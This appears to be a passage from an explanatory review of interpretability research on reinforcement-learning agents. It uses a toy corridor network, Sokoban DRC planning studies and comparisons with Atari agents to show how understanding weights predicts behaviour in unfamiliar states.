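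### Why a mechanism can predict unfamiliar situations

A network uses the same weights in every state, including states it did not encounter in training. Someone who knows what the weights do can therefore work out how the network will act in a new state, whereas someone who has only a summary of its past behaviour has to assume that the old pattern continues.

The seven-cell corridor shows the difference. Suppose a tiny network computes

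score = a × (coin's cell) + b × (agent's cell) + c

and goes right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. With a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, it always goes right. With a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, it goes towards the coin. On the training path, the first set of weights gives scores of 1, 1 and 1, and the second gives 3, 2 and 1, so the agent goes right every time in both cases. No record of those moves could tell the two networks apart, but the three weights can. If the agent is in cell 4 and the coin in cell 1, the coin-seeking network's score is −3, and it will go left.

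An investigator without access to the weights has to experiment on the policy. *RevengeBench* (2026) tests how well language models can do this, using 75 game-playing policies written as programs. The language model has to reconstruct each program from its behaviour and can intervene only in ways the game allows. Such experiments can reach off-policy states, but not the states that the game rules out, which would distinguish between many explanations.

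In convolutional networks like the DRC, a kernel also works the same way on every square, so if we know how it extends a path in one part of the board, we can infer a lot about how it does so in other parts and on larger boards. To be accurate on larger boards, though, the account has to include the fading. "The path grows until it meets a box" is accurate on a 10 by 10 board but would wrongly predict success on a 40 by 40 one.

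Most tests of such predictions have used selected cases. Bush and colleagues show the DRC forming sensible plans in levels with extra boxes, with walls that appear or disappear during play, and even without the agent. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that its DRC solved a well-known 13 by 17 level once the output layer had been replaced. These successes show that the plan representation still works in unfamiliar levels, but not how often an account of the mechanism predicts the right move there. Measuring that would require predictions made in advance on a random sample of such levels.

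### Sokoban agents and Atari agents

These networks were easier to understand than an Atari agent trained on one game, for several reasons. Sokoban is played on a small grid, and each channel of the DRC has a number for each square, so a researcher can lay the network's activity over the board. The 256-unit layer of the first DQN can't be viewed this way because it combines information from the whole screen. A network can still have readable maps when its input is an image, as the maze network does halfway through.

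Researchers also knew what a good solution to Sokoban looks like. Computer scientists have studied search for decades, so it was natural to look for planned moves and for paths growing from both ends. Researchers who look for what they expect may find only that, and the edits reduce this risk but don't remove it. It is much less clear what algorithm a Ms Pac-Man agent would use, or whether it uses one at all. If the agent has memorised its screens, an account of its mechanism would be little more than a list, as would a faithful summary of its behaviour.

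The greatest difference is probably in the training. The Sokoban network had 900,000 levels, the maze network 100,000 and the Heist network an unlimited supply, so memorising each level would not have been an easy way to earn reward. This fits the diversity hypothesis but doesn't test it, because none of these studies compares its network with one trained on few levels. A direct test would be to train the same DRC on 100 levels and look for extension kernels. The type of variety also matters, as it did with CoinRun's coin. Training on 100,000 layouts did not teach the maze network to go consistently to the cheese.
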